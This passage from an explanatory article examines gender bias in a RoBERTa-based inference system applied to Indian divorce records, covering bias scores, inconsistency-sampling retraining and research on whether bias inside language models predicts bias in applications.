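| Flipped, fair system | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| Flipped, biased system | 0.26 | 0.30 | −0.04 |

The biased system's gaps add up to 0.26. If the bias shifts both gaps by the same amount, that shift is half the sum, 0.13, and the true gap in the records is 0.17 instead of 0.30. So 0.269 on a scale that runs to 2 is a larger problem than it sounds, because a shift of 0.13 would be about a third of the average gap in the group's final results for verbs of physical harm (0.41) and about two thirds of the average gap for the other verbs (0.19).

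The score uses absolute values, so it doesn't show whether the system favoured male or female torturers, and the group doesn't report the direction separately. The score also doesn't measure accuracy, so a useless system that answered "neutral" to everything would have a bias score of zero.

### Inconsistency sampling

To repair the system, Dutta and colleagues used a method called inconsistency sampling. They looked for sentences where the system's answer changed after flipping, for example where it accepted a sentence with a violent husband but not the version with a violent wife. At least one of the two answers must be wrong, so annotators spend their time on cases where the system needs correcting. Two annotators labelled the examples independently and agreed almost perfectly (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.96). The group added the labelled examples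 to the training data, retrained the system and repeated the process.

Each round added 60 examples, six for each of the ten verbs. The scores after each round are averages over five training runs. The last column shows half the score, which is the shift in a typical verb's gap under the same assumption as before.

| Stage | Bias score | Implied shift in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.269 | 0.135 |
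| Round 1 | 0.177 ± 0.021 | 0.089 |
| Round 2 | 0.110 ± 0.024 | 0.055 |
| Round 3 | 0.103 ± 0.023 | 0.052 |

With only 180 examples, the score fell by 62 percent. Nearly all of the drop came in the first two rounds. The third lowered the score by less than the variation between runs, so the group stopped there. They also tried a "bias-aware" version of the AllenNLP system, which started with a lower score, 0.20, but had fallen only to 0.133 after three rounds.

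It's less clear why the method worked. Dutta and colleagues don't compare it with adding 180 randomly chosen court sentences, so some of the gain may have come from the system adapting to Indian legal prose. They also don't report the system's accuracy before and after retraining, though they checked 200 pairs of sentences and hypotheses by hand and found that these agreed with the overall results.

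Someone who needs only the totals can remove any constant shift, without labelling or retraining, by subtracting the flipped gap from the original gap and halving the result. In the made-up example, this gives (0.30 + 0.04)/2, or 0.17. The correction wouldn't fix the system's mistakes on individual sentences, which matter if anyone wants to look up particular cases.

### Whether the cloze gap caused the NLI bias

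The group found gender gaps in RoBERTa's word predictions and a gender bias in a system built on RoBERTa, but they didn't show that the gaps caused the bias. They didn't measure the agent and theme scores again after retraining, and they didn't build NLI systems on BERT or Megatron for comparison.

The NLI system may also have picked up bias during fine-tuning, when developers train a pretrained model further on examples that people have labelled for the task. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) found in *Debiasing isn't enough!* that masked models pick up social biases at this stage from both the example sentences and their labels. Models that had already been through a debiasing procedure relearned them.

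To test for causation, an investigator could take two copies of RoBERTa, reduce the agent gap in one, fine-tune both on the same NLI examples, and run the flipping audit on each. If the bias scores were equal, the agent gap would probably not be the cause of the bias.

Dutta and colleagues could also have run a rougher check on their existing results by testing whether the verbs with the largest agent gaps had the largest NLI bias. With ten verbs, though, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant.

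### Whether bias in a model predicts bias in its applications

Other researchers have tested this link directly, mostly by correlating bias in many models with bias in the applications built on them. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) made word embeddings more or less biased, then used them to detect hate speech and to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Across hundreds of trained models, they found no correlation that held in general. The exception was the pronoun task with word2vec embeddings, where the correlation was positive and moderate.

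These embeddings are simpler than BERT. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues thought a more complicated model was unlikely to improve matters, but they didn't test one.

The two measurements also had the most in common on the pronoun task, because both used words for careers. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with the words fully matched, and found that correlations were now moderate to high for pronouns, but there was still little or no correlation for hate speech. Even an embedding with a bias score of zero led to a difference of about 0.1 in F1 (an accuracy measure that combines missed answers and false alarms) on the pronoun test, so a good score on the embedding didn't guarantee a fair application.

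*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) also shows that the correlation between bias inside a model and bias in an application depends on the datasets used to measure them. Earlier researchers had found a strong correlation, but they had calculated both measures on the same dataset. When the internal measure was calculated on a different dataset, it accounted for 2.5 percent of the variation in the application's bias (r² = 0.025).

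Matching the two kinds of measure doesn't always make them agree. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) compared 19 newer models, in which a word's representation depends on its sentence. Bias measured in the models themselves didn't necessarily correlate with bias measured in applications, even after corrections for mismatches between the measures and for noise in the test data.

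The study by Kaneko and colleagues is probably the most relevant to the divorce project, because its applications included NLI. They tested seven masked models, including BERT and RoBERTa, along with debiased versions of each. Their NLI test used sentences such as "The accountant ate a bagel", which neither supports nor contradicts "The woman ate a bagel". They found only weak correlations between bias in the models' word predictions and bias in the applications, and they advise against using word-prediction bias alone to decide whether a model is fit for use. But they measured that bias with general collections of stereotypes, which have less in common with their NLI sentences than the agent score has with "A man tortures a woman".

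A strong correlation across only a few models can arise by chance. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2022) reports "no tangible evidence" that bias in pretrained models is related to bias in applications. A year earlier, in a preprint of the same study, Delobelle and colleagues had described some measures of bias in pretrained models as strongly correlated with bias in an application that guesses people's occupations from their biographies. That comparison used five models, and a correlation across five models has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant.

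Kurita and colleagues compared sentences within one system instead of comparing models. Their BERT-based system decides which of two named people a pronoun refers to, or whether it refers to neither. On average it gave "neither" a probability of 13.9 percent for female pronouns and 11.5 percent for male ones, although "neither" was the right answer slightly more often for male pronouns. They also scored each passage by how strongly BERT's word predictions associated its topic with men. The system was more likely to decide that a female pronoun referred to neither person when this score was higher. The rank correlation was weak (0.207) but statistically significant.

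This is the closest published parallel to linking cloze gaps with application errors, and it suggests that the link exists but explains only a small part of the errors. The correlation doesn't prove causation, because topics may differ in other ways that affect the system.

### Other meanings of a fair application

An application can also be unfair by working better for one group of users than for another. In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) tested 13 masked models for this by comparing their predictions for missing words with the words that men and women had supplied. They also measured the models' gender bias with three methods, including the base-rate correction of Kurita and colleagues. RoBERTa's smaller version had one of the largest bias scores by that method, yet its predictions matched men's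 and women's answers almost equally well. Across all 13 models, the correlation between the size of this bias score and the size of the gap in how well predictions matched men's and women's answers is −0.04, calculated from the published figures.

Cabello and colleagues explain this with an invented example. Suppose people in the south often use "northern" as a complaint, and a program that rates the tone of texts has learned to treat the word as negative. Removing that association makes the program worse at rating southerners' complaints and doesn't help northerners, who rarely use the word. A model's associations with a group affect the people who write about that group, who may not belong to it. So a large agent score is poor evidence that a search engine or spam filter will serve women badly. The score is more relevant to programs that draw conclusions from text about women, as the divorce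 project did.

### Newer models

Recent work on chatbots is just as mixed. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same measure of bias for the pretrained model and for the task, and found that bias can carry over from one to the other when people instruct the model with a prompt. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reviews earlier studies and describes weak or negligible correlations between bias in the model and bias in the task after fine-tuning, but stronger ones with prompts and in tasks such as summarising. Developers usually fine-tune BERT-style models, so the weaker correlations are more relevant here.

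*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026), the largest of the recent tests, concerns social class instead of gender. Eight chat models estimated how likely people with various Chilean surnames were to have attended prestigious schools and universities. The same models then scored applicants for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid. Each applicant's record appeared with different surnames but was otherwise identical.

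Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62 percentage points more probability of high status than common ones, but the surname made almost no difference to its scores for applicants. In five of the eight models, the surname's effect on scores was small enough to pass a strict test for no meaningful effect. Across the eight models, the correlation between associations and decisions was 0.201 (p = 0.633).

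With only eight models, the 95 percent interval for that correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong link is still possible. The result for individual models is more informative because it shows that a model can have a strong association and barely use it when the input contains better evidence, as these applicants' records did. A sentence in a court document that plainly names the torturer also provides better evidence than the association.

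### Reducing the gap in the model

If the cloze gap contributes to errors, an obvious remedy is to shrink it before building applications on the model. Hossain and colleagues tried this for occupations. They continued BERT's fill-in-the-blank training on 3,242 news sentences containing "he" or "she" and one of 60 occupations, along with a gender-swapped copy of each sentence.

The effect on word prediction was large. The smaller BERT's average preference between "he" and "she" fell from 1.27 to 0.08 on their logarithmic scale, which is a drop in the ratio from about 2.4:1 to 1.06:1. For "his" and "her", the score fell from 2.51 to 0.36. However, the group trained a separate copy of the model for each pair of words and used the same 60 occupations in the training sentences as in the test. They don't report results for other occupations, so the models may have learned to treat these jobs equally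 without changing much else.

Hossain and colleagues also fine-tuned the altered models to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Accuracy for the smaller BERT was 92.4 percent, almost the same as before. This suggests that the extra training did little damage, but it doesn't measure whether the application became fairer. Film reviews may also be a poor test for damage. *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models* (2023) found that standard tests underestimate the effects of debiasing, because debiasing is most likely to affect sentences with gendered or stereotypical words, and a test may contain few of them.

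To cover agents and themes, the method would need training sentences that contain two people and a verb, with both "the man guided the woman" and "the woman guided the man" included. It would also need to work on RoBERTa, which Hossain and colleagues left out because its vocabulary splits many occupation names into pieces. That should be less of a problem with "man" and "woman", which are common words.

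The improvement may not last. Kaneko and colleagues tested three debiasing methods, one of which was also extra training on gender-swapped text, and found that the debiased models relearned biases during fine-tuning. Inconsistency sampling avoids this problem because it corrects the finished system, but it needs labelled examples for each new application.

### Testing the application

A large agent score means that a BERT-style model assigns "man" a much higher probability than "woman" as the subject of the tested sentences. That is a reason to test any application built on the model that has to work out who did what to whom. The score doesn't predict how often such an application will be wrong, or even in which direction. The test is still necessary when the score is near zero, because fine-tuning can introduce its own bias.

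The test should use the application's real inputs. For a system like the one in the divorce project, an investigator could take 400 sentences that people agree describe a husband harming his wife, flip the genders, and count how many the system gets right in each version. If it recognises the harm in 90 percent of the original sentences and 80 percent of the flipped ones, the 10-point difference directly estimates the size and direction of the bias. If the system gets a tenth of the sentences right in only one version, the margin of error would be about 3 points. Unlike the published bias score, this test would also expose a system that answers "neutral" to everything.

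It's worth repeating the count with sentences that describe a wife harming her husband, and with reworded hypotheses such as "The husband tortured the wife" or "A woman was tortured by a man". In an earlier test of a RoBERTa-based NLI system, passive wording reversed which gender the system treated better. Sentences that mention torture without making clear who did it need a separate count. The right answer for these is "neutral" for both hypotheses, and the investigator should check whether the system identifies the husband as the torturer anyway.
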